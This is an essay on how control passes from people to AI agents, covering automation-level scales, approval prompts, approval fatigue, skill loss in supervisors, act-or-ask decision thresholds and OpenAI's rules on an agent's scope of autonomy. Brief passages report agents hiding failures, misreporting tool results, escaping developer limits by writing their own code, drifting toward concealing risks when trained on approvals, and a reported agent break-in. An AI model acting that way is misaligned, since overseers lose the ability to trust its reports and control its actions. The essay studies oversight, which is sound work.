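# Interfaces that hand control to machines, and the oversight that remains when machines act

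## How control passes from people to machines

Automation is the use of a machine to do all or part of a task that a person used to do or could do. In direct manipulation, the person carries out each step and sees its effect at once. For example, dragging a file moves it, and turning a dial warms a room. Delegation gives the machine more control, because the person sets a goal and leaves the machine to choose and carry out the steps. An agent is software that pursues such a goal by taking actions in other systems, such as a shop's website or a heating controller. Most agents today run on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to respond to ordinary language, so a person can now hand over a goal by typing a sentence.

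In 1997, Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated whether people should manipulate software directly or delegate tasks to agents, as the textbook chapter *Automation* recounts (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025). Maes argued that agents can store a user's habits, offer help before being asked and keep working from one session to the next. Shneiderman answered that people who manipulate things directly can predict what will happen, explore, feel in charge and keep their skills. The two eventually agreed that users should be able to manipulate the agents themselves. Their agreement does not settle how many of an agent's choices a person should see, or when.

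### Four stages and ten levels

A machine can take over one part of a task and leave the rest to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, deciding what to do, and acting. When a pilot is flying towards high ground, an instrument that measures the distance to the ground automates the gathering. Software that projects the flight path into a hillside automates the interpretation. If the software also recommends a climb, it automates part of the decision, and if it pulls the aircraft up, it automates the action. The pilot has a different job in each case, although all four could be called automated ground avoidance.

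Within a stage, a machine can take more or less control, and engineers still describe how much with a ten-level scale from Sheridan and Verplank (1978). Their report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied people who control underwater vehicles and their robot arms from a distance. Nobody at the time could build a robot that would do this work alone, so the report set out the arrangements between full manual control and a machine that needs no one. At level 1 the person makes every decision and takes every action without help from the computer. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers all the options, a few, or one. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, then tells the person always, only if asked, or only if it decides to. At level 10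 it decides everything and ignores the person.

The most important step is from level 5, where the system does nothing until an absent person returns, to level 6, where it acts without them. In Hornbæk and colleagues' aircraft example, a system that recommends a climb, which the pilot may ignore, is at level 4. A system that takes control when the pilot fails to react is somewhere from level 5 to level 8, depending on how long it waits and what it tells the crew.

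Sheridan and Verplank's original table ran to three pages and covered only "a single elemental decisive step", as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. Later authors shortened it to a ten-line list and applied it to whole systems, and Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than he and Verplank expected. Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form an ordered scale. A computer that narrows the options to three ranks low, at level 3. But if the person has no other way of finding out what the options were, as when someone picks from the first three search results, the filter has already made most of the decision. And almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough. Shneiderman, in a 2020 article that the STS Roundtable carries, objects that a one-dimensional scale can only represent cases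 in which more automation means less human control.

These objections seem right, and they are a reason to ask about levels separately for each stage and decision. But the list is still useful as a quick way to find out what happens when the person says nothing.

### What an easy request leaves open

Each control on an interface lets a person make a choice. Removing a control makes the interface easier to use, but the choice must still be made. A heating system with fewer controls, for example, still needs a room temperature and a time for the boiler to start. Either a default (the setting that applies unless the user changes it) determines these, or the software works them out on the spot. An easy request is usually short, and the machine fills in whatever the person leaves out.

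A person who wants the house warm by six might use one of three kinds of heating control. With a dial on each radiator, they turn up the heat at about four in the rooms they mean to use, and turn it down again if the place gets stuffy. With a weekly schedule, they make the same choices once, and the controller repeats them every day, including days when nobody is home. With a conversational agent, they type "have the house warm by six" and go back to work.

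| Choice | Dial | Schedule | Conversational agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | The person, by feel | The person, once, in advance | The agent, from a default, past settings or a guess at what "warm" means |
| Start time | The person, on the day | The person, once; the controller repeats it | The agent, from the weather and how fast the house warms up |
| Rooms | The person, radiator by radiator | The person, or whoever installed the heating zones | The agent, which may take "the house" to mean every room |
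| Cost | The person, roughly, from past bills | The person, when writing the schedule; nobody on the day | The agent, if its maker built in energy prices; otherwise nobody |

The choices also depend on each other, so one vague word can change several of them. Suppose the house is at 15 degrees, warms by two degrees an hour, and has electric heating that draws six kilowatts. If the agent takes "warm" to mean 19 degrees, it has to start heating at four o'clock and will use about 12 kilowatt-hours. If it aims for 21 degrees instead, it has to start at three and will use about 18. "Six" could also mean morning or evening, and today only or every day.

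The user can take choices back by giving more detailed instructions. A request to heat the kitchen to 20 degrees by six this evening, for no more than two pounds, settles nearly everything in the table. But it takes about as much thought as setting the schedule did, and the agent was supposed to save the user that effort. The agent can ask about the gaps instead, though each question returns some of the work to the user along with the control. Some of the control also goes to the company that made the machine, because people there chose the default temperature and decided whether the agent would consider price.

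The same shift happens in investing and driving. An investor can order a hundred shares of a named company at no more than a stated price. If the investor instead asks an agent to put some savings into something safe, the agent decides which shares to buy, when, at what price, and what counts as "safe". Similarly, a driver who types in a destination instead of picking each road from a paper map leaves the software to choose the roads and weigh travel time against tolls and awkward junctions.

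An interface can become easier to use without taking control from the user. Hornbæk and colleagues give power steering as an example of a machine that extends what a person can do. The car supplies most of the force, but the driver still decides where the wheels point. An automatic gearbox goes a little further by taking over the chore of changing gear, including the small decision of when to do it. People give up much less control when an interface only makes their decisions easier to carry out than when it leaves them fewer decisions to make.

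### Checking before, during and after

A person who no longer makes the choices can still check them, sometimes before the machine acts. One way is through a mandate, a recorded permission that states what an agent may do, up to what amount and for how long. A mandate for the heating might cover any room, up to 21 degrees and five pounds a day, until the end of March. Software can enforce these amounts as hard limits, which stop the action whatever the user wants at the time, or show a soft warning, which the user can dismiss.

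Human oversight during an action takes two main forms. With a human in the loop, the action waits until a person approves it, as at level 5 of the old scale. This is usually done with an approval prompt, a message that stops the machine until the person allows or refuses one action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The moment when the person resumes control is called a takeover. Some designers replace the person with an automatic checker, software that reviews a proposed action and allows or blocks it without asking anyone.

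Each arrangement depends on somebody paying attention. Johnson and colleagues noticed that Sheridan and Verplank's description of level 6 depends on a person following what the computer does, yet their list of the task's functions contains no stop function. People who face many prompts may develop approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes even when it is wrong, also weakens their review. People who only watch can lose situation awareness, the knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

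After a machine acts, people can read the log, undo what can be undone, and hold someone to account. How much these checks can repair depends on the action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the designer decides whether a person must approve an action, but whether the action can be reversed depends on the action itself and on what reversing it would take. A user can turn down the heating in an overheated house in a second, but cannot recover the electricity already used, or a share that the agent sold at a bad price.

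Real systems mix these arrangements. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a prototype that helps dispatchers run a mine. For each class of situation, each agent can be set to suggest actions, to act once the dispatcher approves, or to act alone within a list of reversible actions that people authorised beforehand. Irreversible or safety-critical actions go to a human dispatcher. In the prototype, only the settings enforce this rule, because the separate layer of safety rules exists only in the reference design, so anyone who can change the settings can presumably change the rule.

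### Five roles for the user of an agent

The 1978 scale describes single decisions, but an agent built on a language model may make hundreds in an afternoon. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, therefore sorts agents by the role left to the user. In its example, the same agent, with the same model, tools (a web browser, a way to run code and a document editor) and computer, receives the same request at every level, which is to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

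As an operator, the user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request or completes a line of code. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's draft plan, and the two divide the work. The user might keep the data analysis and hand over the reading, and can take back any of the agent's work at any time. As a consultant, the user comments while the agent does the research. The user can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over the controls.

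As an approver, the user sees the plan, but the agent doesn't wait for comments on it. The agent returns to the user only when it needs something such as a password or approval for a consequential action. As an observer, the user can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

When it is time to write up the findings, an agent whose user is a consultant may ask what the user wants from the report. An agent whose user is an approver has already chosen a casual document in bullet points and asks only for confirmation. Both users have a say in the format, but only the consultant can consider it before the agent proposes one. An approver also has less control than a human in the loop for every action, because the approver is consulted only about blockers and actions that the user or the agent has marked as needing approval. The approver role corresponds to the second-highest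 level of autonomy in this scheme.

Feng and colleagues conclude from the comparison that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, while a less capable one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which grows with the tools an agent can use. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency but may run all day in the background without anyone monitoring it.

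The five versions illustrate the claim, and nobody ran them as an experiment. The logical point doesn't need one, since a developer can add or remove a prompt without changing the model. But this doesn't show whether developers will limit autonomy as capability rises, and some scales link the two. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets the five roles beside an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, in which the levels of autonomy correlate with how general the AI's abilities are. The test that Feng and colleagues propose also depends partly on capability. An evaluator would first run the agent alone, then add human help until the agent passes a threshold, and assign a level based on how much help it needed. An agent could move up that ranking by getting better at the tasks, with no change in what its designer intended.

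Their distinction has still caught on. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already on the market, classifies products by the five roles and records which actions need the user's approval, whether one approval covers the actions that follow, and whether the user can revoke it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines its own scale, based on how much accountability an organisation is willing to accept for an agent. It predicts that most real applications will stay in the lowest three of its five levels, where a person invokes or supervises the agent.

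Zhu and Cai (2026) note in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a weak model can hold broad credentials while a strong one may have no authority to act. They also think a narrow coding agent may be easier to verify than a stronger model that operates somebody's account by clicking, because people can test the agent's work and compare it line by line with the earlier version. In the research they reviewed, which runs to the end of August 2026, the evidence that agents can reach more systems was more convincing than the evidence that anyone can verify what they do there. They describe this as a judgement about selected studies and did not measure the whole field.

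### Who decides in a coding session

In programming, people have delegated enough work to agents for someone to count the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In these sessions a person types a prompt, the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands, and the person types the next prompt.

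Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session. The model sorted them into planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), and credited each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four prompts, and each prompt set off about ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred.

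In terms of the four stages, people kept most of the deciding and the machine did most of the acting. But Claude made about three in ten planning decisions, and execution also involves decisions, some of which (such as which command to run) can matter more than the plan. The percentages don't account for how much each decision matters.

The number of actions Claude took per prompt also varied with who made the decisions. Claude took about eight actions when the person made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. The number was also higher for people with more expertise. A prompt from someone the model rated a novice at the task led to about five actions, and a prompt from an expert led to about 12. An expert's prompt probably leaves less for the agent to guess, so it can do more before it needs another prompt, though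 the figures alone can't show that this is the reason.

There are good reasons for caution about these numbers. Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in showing that people stay in charge of the plan. A model classified both decisions and expertise by reading transcripts. The company checked its labels for the type of work against automatic records, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code showed code changes. But that check doesn't test whether the model correctly identified who made each decision. Anthropic concedes that such classifiers are hard to validate at scale, partly because sessions can be too long and complex for human labels to serve as the truth. The analysis also leaves out non-interactive use, in which nobody exchanges prompts with the agent. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity, and people presumably make the fewest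 decisions there.

Even in the interactive sessions, four prompts with ten actions each come to about forty actions. A person who approved each one would answer ten approval requests for every instruction they typed.

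## The view that a person should decide every action that matters

People who want a person to stay in charge usually want software to take no action with serious consequences unless somebody has understood and chosen it. Hardly anyone defends ten approval requests for every instruction. Some of their reasons come from screen design, and others come from factories and cockpits, where people supervised machines long before language models existed.

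### Shneiderman's case and Maes's reply

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), a transcript of debates held that year, opens with Shneiderman's aims. They included predictability and a sense of control, but he expected the central issue to be whether users take responsibility for their actions. The other aims support this one, because people can fairly be held responsible for an action only if they knew what it would do. In the systems he praised, each action was quick, small and reversible, and the screen responded within a tenth of a second, so users saw their mistakes immediately and could undo them.

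Shneiderman also thought that people notice things nobody would think to ask a machine for. His laboratory had plotted 4,700 young offenders as dots on a screen, by age and by days waited for a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and many had waited far longer. Some dots also formed odd lines, which his team took for a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found groups of young people from one county, brought in on the same day on the same drug charge. An agent told to find late cases would presumably have returned a list of them, and nobody would have noticed the drug raids.

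Shneiderman accepted automation that stays in the background. A car engine adjusts itself to the temperature and the fuel mixture, but the driver still knows what the pedal does. He objected when a machine's own choices made its behaviour hard to predict, or let people blame "the computer" for what a programmer or operator had done. A note beside the transcript gives an example. Maes had called Shneiderman's autofocus camera a kind of agent, and a colleague used it to photograph one of the debates. Most of the pictures came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman divided the blame for this one automated decision among himself, for not explaining the camera, the photographer, and the manufacturer, whose design gave no warning.

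Maes replied that people have too much to do, and that when the workload gets high enough they have to delegate, as professors do to students. A better interface doesn't remove this need. She said that she wouldn't repair her car even if its engine had a perfect interface, because she would rather spend the time on something else. Her group at MIT had built Kasbah, a marketplace of agents that bought and sold second-hand goods. A user could tell an agent to ask $12 for a U2 album, accept no less than $9, take up to two months and hold out on price until near the end. These instructions amounted to a mandate, and the user didn't need to follow the haggling.

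When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes answered that she had chosen tasks where errors would do little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to make agents that always do the right thing. She also agreed that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it, and that they should take responsibility for what it does. Her reply refutes the idea that people should do everything themselves, but not the narrower claim that a person should make the decisions that matter. People now give agents tasks where mistakes can do far more harm than in the ones she chose.

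### What automation leaves for people to do

Shneiderman warned the audience that in a control room emergency, people can do only what they have rehearsed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why they might not have rehearsed what they need to do. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft, and used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one might expect.

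Her argument begins with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The machine gets the easy parts, and the operator keeps whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate. The operator is also left to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few actions and the output settles smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may start to overshoot too, and then struggle to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections. They also need more skill than usual, because they take over when something has gone wrong.

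Knowledge of the plant fades in the same way, and people who never ran it by hand may never acquire it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators also need a feel for the current state of the process. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get it, but someone who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds doesn't have that time.

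Monitoring a machine is also hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Alarms can replace this watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm breaks. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. Companies buy the computer because it decides faster or better than the operator, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

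Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She did not propose handing the work back to them, although people often cite her in support of human control. She thought a plant should shut down automatically if it could do so cheaply. Where a failure develops within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, and if nobody could build one and a failure would be unacceptable, she thought the plant should not exist. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, she argued, the computer must decide by methods, and at a speed, that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient.

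Her paper is short, draws on other people's studies, and gives no rate at which skills decline. The half-hour figure comes from people watching displays on which almost nothing happens. Someone supervising a coding agent faces a flood of varied text instead, so the figure may not apply. The argument about lost practice carries over better, because it depends only on the machine doing the work that used to keep the person in training.

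### How checking agents may wear people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and add that overseeing an agent damages the abilities the work requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society.

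Deciding every action that matters is a job few people could do well for long. The user wants the agent to finish a task and must also judge whether each step is safe. That requires following the plan, the tools the agent picks, the inputs it gives them and the text it produces, all of which arrive faster than anyone can read. The agent's own account may not help, since agents sometimes hide a failure or give reasons that did not drive their actions. Tired people then fall back on quick habits of judgement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this decline "oversight saturation", and adds that the load grows with the number of agents and that the problem can exist long before a failure gets through.

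Much of the evidence concerns people who used AI to do a task, not people who checked an agent. Mitchell and colleagues cite one study, co-authored by Pattie Maes, that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and another that followed doctors who had worked with AI during colonoscopies. The study closest to their claim, co-authored by Passi, looked at experienced developers who supervise coding agents. The developers assumed that the agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are small automatic checks on pieces of a program. The study shows that these developers took shortcuts, but not that they were better at checking before they had agents to supervise.

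The newest part of the argument is that careless approvals can feed back into training. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by signals such as how often users complete tasks or object. A tired user might approve a plan because it reads well, where an alert user would study it and refuse. If the developer counts that approval as success, training favours the features that led to it, such as confident summaries, fewer interruptions and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Those features make the next plan harder to examine, so the next approval is more careless, and it too is used in training.

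Suppose two versions of an agent propose the same risky plan. Users approve it 80% of the time when the first version lists the risks, and 95% of the time when the second leaves them out. A developer who trains on approvals will move the agent towards the second version without intending to hide anything.

Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential loop, and they cite no deployed agent in which anyone has observed all of it. There is evidence for some of the links, for example that users prefer and trust models that agree with them too readily. Whether the full loop occurs depends on how much weight a company gives to approvals in training, which outsiders usually can't see. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a company could break the loop by testing approvals against an independent measure of how well people are reviewing before treating them as a sign of quality.

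### Five remedies

The authors list more than twenty remedies, some for the companies that build agents and some for the organisations that use them. The first of the five discussed here is to have people record their own view before the agent gives its recommendation. A developer with a crashing program might write down the likely cause before opening the agent's diagnosis. People tend to drift towards an answer they have already seen, a bias called anchoring. A written guess gives them something to compare with the agent's answer and leaves a record that others can examine later. The drawback is that the developer has to do part of the diagnosis.

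Batch review replaces many small prompts with one larger one. If an agent is renaming a customer field in nine files, it finishes all nine and then shows the developer a single comparison of the old and new code. The developer can see whether the changes fit together, which they couldn't see from nine separate prompts. This works only when the agent can prepare its changes without putting them into effect, so irreversible actions, such as sending an email, still need their own prompts.

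In discussing planted errors, which they call canaries, Mitchell and colleagues cite research on airport security. Baggage-screening software inserts images of threats into X-ray pictures of real bags to test whether the screener spots them. An organisation could put a known mistake into an agent's output in the same way, and give a reviewer who misses it a break, a different task or more training. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Airports avoid this problem because a fake knife in a suitcase doesn't make the scanner look faulty. But a planted error in an agent's code makes the agent look worse than it is, unless reviewers know that some errors are planted. The organisation also has to make sure it removes every planted error.

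Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with the agent and without it. A programmer could review the agent's code for most of the week and write code by hand on Fridays. Bainbridge suggested a period of hands-on control in each shift for the same reason. Rotation is probably the most direct remedy for lost skill, but a manager who bought the agent to save time will be tempted to drop rotation first.

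The last remedy is to choose a reviewer who doesn't benefit from an approval. If a salesperson earns a bonus for each contract sent out, a colleague with no share in the bonus should check the contracts that the salesperson's agent drafts. A company can arrange this, but someone who uses an agent to shop or run the heating can't, because the same person wants the result and approves it. Rotation and planted errors also depend on an employer paying for the extra time, so the programme fits workplaces much better than homes.

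The authors admit that tracking how long people take over each review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better. Early evidence also suggests that users may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) raise a more general doubt in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. They apply Bainbridge's idea to the discipline's own standard remedies, such as training, procedures and better design, and ask whether these can make a problem worse. An extra check could do so if it gives a tired reviewer one more thing to click through.

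### Three objections

The first objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is already running. That is a good reason to distrust the comparison, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. They also cite people who describe losing their concentration, but a personal blog, an anonymous Reddit post and a newsletter by a doctor who gave up AI note-taking can't show how common the problem is or whether it lasts. Their third point is that agents improve too quickly for people to keep up, and that better reasoning can make some errors worse. One study found that better reasoning made models more likely to invent tools or misreport what a tool did. Bainbridge offers a stronger answer, which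 is that if skill fades through disuse, people will get worse at supervising the more years they spend doing it.

The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The authors partly agree, and several of their own remedies are tools. But they note that users rarely study an explanation in detail, that it may be wrong, and that it can anchor the reader to the agent's answer. Better software also can't give an exhausted reviewer time to rest. This reply works against the claim that explanations alone are enough, but it has less force against a tool that makes the decision itself, such as an automatic checker that blocks a dangerous command. The authors accept automatic checks for properties that need no judgement, and they don't say how much would be left for a person once those checks became good.

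The third objection is that progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. The authors reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They can also point to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, since their references include an investigation of it by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This reply seems right about today's agents, but their argument about the long run is weaker. They say that perfect agents are neither realistic nor desirable, partly because different users want conflicting things. Somebody has to settle those conflicts, but a person could do that in advance, without approving each action.

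### The argument against full autonomy

A year earlier, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, had argued that some agents should not be built. They describe five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a program only displays what the model writes. At the next three, the model chooses between two branches of the program, then picks a tool and its inputs, then decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the highest, it writes new code and runs it. Below that level, developers control what code the agent can reach, so they can block actions such as contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could get around those limits in ways the developers didn't foresee.

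To compare the levels, they collected descriptions of agents from product pages, surveys, case studies and news articles, and sorted the claimed benefits and harms under values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They concluded that risks to safety, privacy and security grow as users give up control. They also say that some benefits grow, including how much help an agent can give. So when they say they find no clear benefit in full autonomy, they presumably mean none that would justify the last step. They ranked the levels by reasoning about what each one makes possible, and didn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

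How much their proposal would forbid depends on the definition of a fully autonomous agent. In the table of levels, an agent is fully autonomous if it creates and executes new code, which includes any coding agent that writes and runs a script. In the text, the code must also go "beyond predefined constraints", so the proposal would allow an agent confined to a sealed copy of a project and mostly rule out agents without enforced limits. The second definition is much easier to defend, and it fits their support for semi-autonomous systems.

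The main historical example for this view is a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People found the error by comparing different warning systems, which gave them information that did not come from the faulty computers. Someone who approves an agent's action after reading only the agent's summary has nothing to compare it with. The example supports human judgement when the person has independent information, which an approval prompt often doesn't provide.

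### Which actions matter

The people who call most firmly for human judgement have also collected much of the evidence that it fails. The call and the evidence are consistent if people judge well except when they are tired, rushed or out of practice, as the remedies assume. But Mitchell and colleagues note that breaks, rotation, planted errors and separate roles keep working even when the reviewer's judgement has slipped, because they don't depend on it. The most robust part of their programme is therefore the way the reviewer's work is organised, which takes time that the agent was meant to save.

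Asking for fewer decisions reduces that burden. Mitchell and colleagues recommend written limits on what an agent may do without approval, so that people can save their attention for the choices that need it. If only four of the forty actions in a typical coding session mattered, a person could read those four requests carefully. But someone has to pick the four, and an action's name is a poor guide to whether it matters. Deleting a file may be routine tidying or may destroy the only copy. Users who sort the actions in advance have to foresee such cases. They could let the agent sort actions as it goes, but then the agent would decide which of its own actions a person checks.

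## The view that people should set the terms and step in when needed

Some designers accept that an agent will often decide when a person looks at its work, and they try to make it decide well. Because each approval prompt uses some of a person's limited attention, they want the agent to ask only when the answer is likely to change the result. The person sets the goal and limits before the work starts and can watch or stop the agent at any time. This keeps the person mostly on the loop, and in the loop only for the few actions that need approval under those limits or that the agent chooses to raise.

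Designers need a way to work out when an agent's question is worth asking, because asking too often brings back the flood of prompts and asking too rarely leaves the person to discover mistakes afterwards.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

A rule for when software should act and when it should ask is older than today's agents. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), published two years after the debates between Shneiderman and Maes, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz argued that software could combine direct manipulation with agents. His example was LookOut, a program that worked inside Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from its text how likely the user was to want an appointment. If the probability was low, it did nothing. If it was middling, it asked the user, and if it was high, it opened the calendar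 and filled in the details for the user to correct.

To find the boundaries, Horvitz compared four outcomes. The software either acts or doesn't, and the user either wants the action or doesn't. If p is the probability that the user wants it, the expected value of acting is p times the value of a wanted action, plus (1 − p) times the value of an unwanted one. The expected value of doing nothing comes from the other two outcomes in the same way. The two are equal when

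p = L / (L + G)

where L is what an unwanted action loses compared with doing nothing, and G is what a wanted action gains. Above that probability the software should act.

Horvitz drew this as lines on a graph and gave no figures, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a right action is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −9 and no action is worth 0. If p is the chance that the action is right, then on average acting is worth p − 9(1 − p), or 10p − 9. This is above zero only when p is above 90%. A machine that is right eight times in ten should not act, because its eight right actions would add 8 and its two wrong ones would subtract 18.

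Now suppose that the machine can ask first, that each question subtracts 0.1 for the person's time and distraction, and that the person always answers correctly. The machine then never takes a wrong action, so asking is worth p − 0.1, which is better than doing nothing when p is above 10%. Acting without asking is better than asking when 10p − 9 is greater than p − 0.1, which happens when p is above about 98.9%.

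| Chance that the action is right | Value of acting | Value of asking | Value of doing nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −8.5 | −0.05 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 50% | −4 | 0.4 | 0 | Ask |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 | Ask |
| 99.5% | 0.95 | 0.895 | 0 | Act |

The upper boundary is the confidence above which the machine should act without asking. Asking a question costs 0.1 and prevents a wrong action, so the machine should skip it only when the chance of a mistake times the mistake's cost is below 0.1. If a mistake costs 9, the chance must be below about 1.1%. If the action is irreversible and a mistake costs 99, it must be below about 0.1%, which means the machine needs 99.9% confidence. When nobody is there to answer, the same increase in cost raises the confidence needed to act from 90% to 99%. The 10% boundary doesn't move, because a correct answer prevents the mistake however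 much it would have cost.

The boundaries also shift with circumstances. Horvitz noted that an unwanted calendar window does more harm to someone who is concentrating on another task, so the program should be surer before it opens one. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the program can act when it is less sure. The penalty for asking a question matters too. If it is 0.5 instead of 0.1, asking is worthwhile only when the program is between 50% and about 94% sure, and if it is 0.9 or more, asking is never worthwhile.

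LookOut could also make a wrong guess less disruptive. When it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week and let the user pick. Similarly, an agent can draft an email without sending it, or move a file to a folder from which the user can recover it.

Horvitz described a working system but did not test whether people managed their calendars better with it. He did collect timings from several users, and found that they wanted the program to wait longer before offering help when a message was long than when it was short.

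### What the rule takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the person answers correctly. If they instead approve every right action but catch only half of the wrong ones, asking is worthwhile only when the machine's confidence is between about 84% and 98%. Below 84% it should do nothing, because too many mistakes would get past the person. If the person catches only one wrong action in ten, asking is not worthwhile at any level of confidence. The value of asking therefore depends on how well the person reviews the action, and a tired approver may miss most errors.

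Some questions are also much easier for users to answer than others. LookOut in effect asked whether the user wanted an appointment, which the user knew better than anyone. A coding agent may ask whether it can run a command that changes a customer database. The user knows they want the change but may not know whether the command will damage the records. They would learn more from a trial run on a copy of the database than from the prompt.

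The machine's confidence also has to match how often it is right. Suppose an agent is 99% confident about a class of actions but gets only 95% of them right. It acts without asking, and each action is worth 0.5 on average, whereas asking would have been worth 0.85. Because the user sees no prompt, they have no reason to suspect that the agent should have asked.

Finally, somebody has to decide how much weight to give mistakes and interruptions. LookOut let users enter these values themselves or set the two boundaries directly. If an agent's maker decides, it has a reason to give interruptions a lot of weight, since users dislike them, and it may give mistakes little weight if the user bears the loss.

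### Written rules for when a model should ask

A designer can set the boundaries without calculating anything, but Horvitz pointed out that such boundaries still imply a view of what each outcome is worth. Companies that train language models do something similar when they write down how a model should behave, as OpenAI (2025) did in the October 2025 version of its public Model Spec. OpenAI said at the time that the models in its products did not yet fully match the document. It revised the Model Spec in August 2026. The changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern matters such as teenage users and false premises, along with a few small edits, so the rules on autonomy have probably changed little.

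When instructions are unclear, OpenAI wants the model to make a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions, and ask when appropriate. The model should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and should not bother them with trivial questions. If it is acting in the world and the user's goal is unclear, it should be more cautious and limit the expected harm from irreversible mistakes. An agent that followed this advice would probably heat a house to the temperature most people like without asking, since the user can easily turn it down, but would ask before selling the user's shares.

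The document also requires a "scope of autonomy", which is equivalent to a mandate. It specifies which parts of the job the model may take on, how much time, money and data access it may use, and when it must pause. The model must stay within the scope even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest, and should ask for a wider scope instead. Every scope must have a time limit, after which the model stops until the user confirms a new scope. OpenAI warns that too narrow a scope could cause approval fatigue.

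In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March, with flights from San Francisco and a hotel near Canary Wharf, and says to book everything through a saved travel account. The model replies with a short list covering the flights, three hotel nights, local transport, a budget of $4,000, the account it will use and a deadline of 24 hours. It says it assumes the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks whether to go ahead. With one question, the model settles what might otherwise have taken half a dozen prompts. But the user never mentioned a budget, and a user who skims the list will accept the limit the model suggested.

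To limit side effects, OpenAI wants the model to prefer actions that cause little disruption and that it can reverse by itself. Before an irreversible step, it might make a backup or try the step out first. In another example, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The model offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. A mistake does less harm if the emails are only archived, so the model needs less confidence to go ahead, though it still checks the plan with the user. In a March 2026 explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI said it wants agents to fill in details by themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

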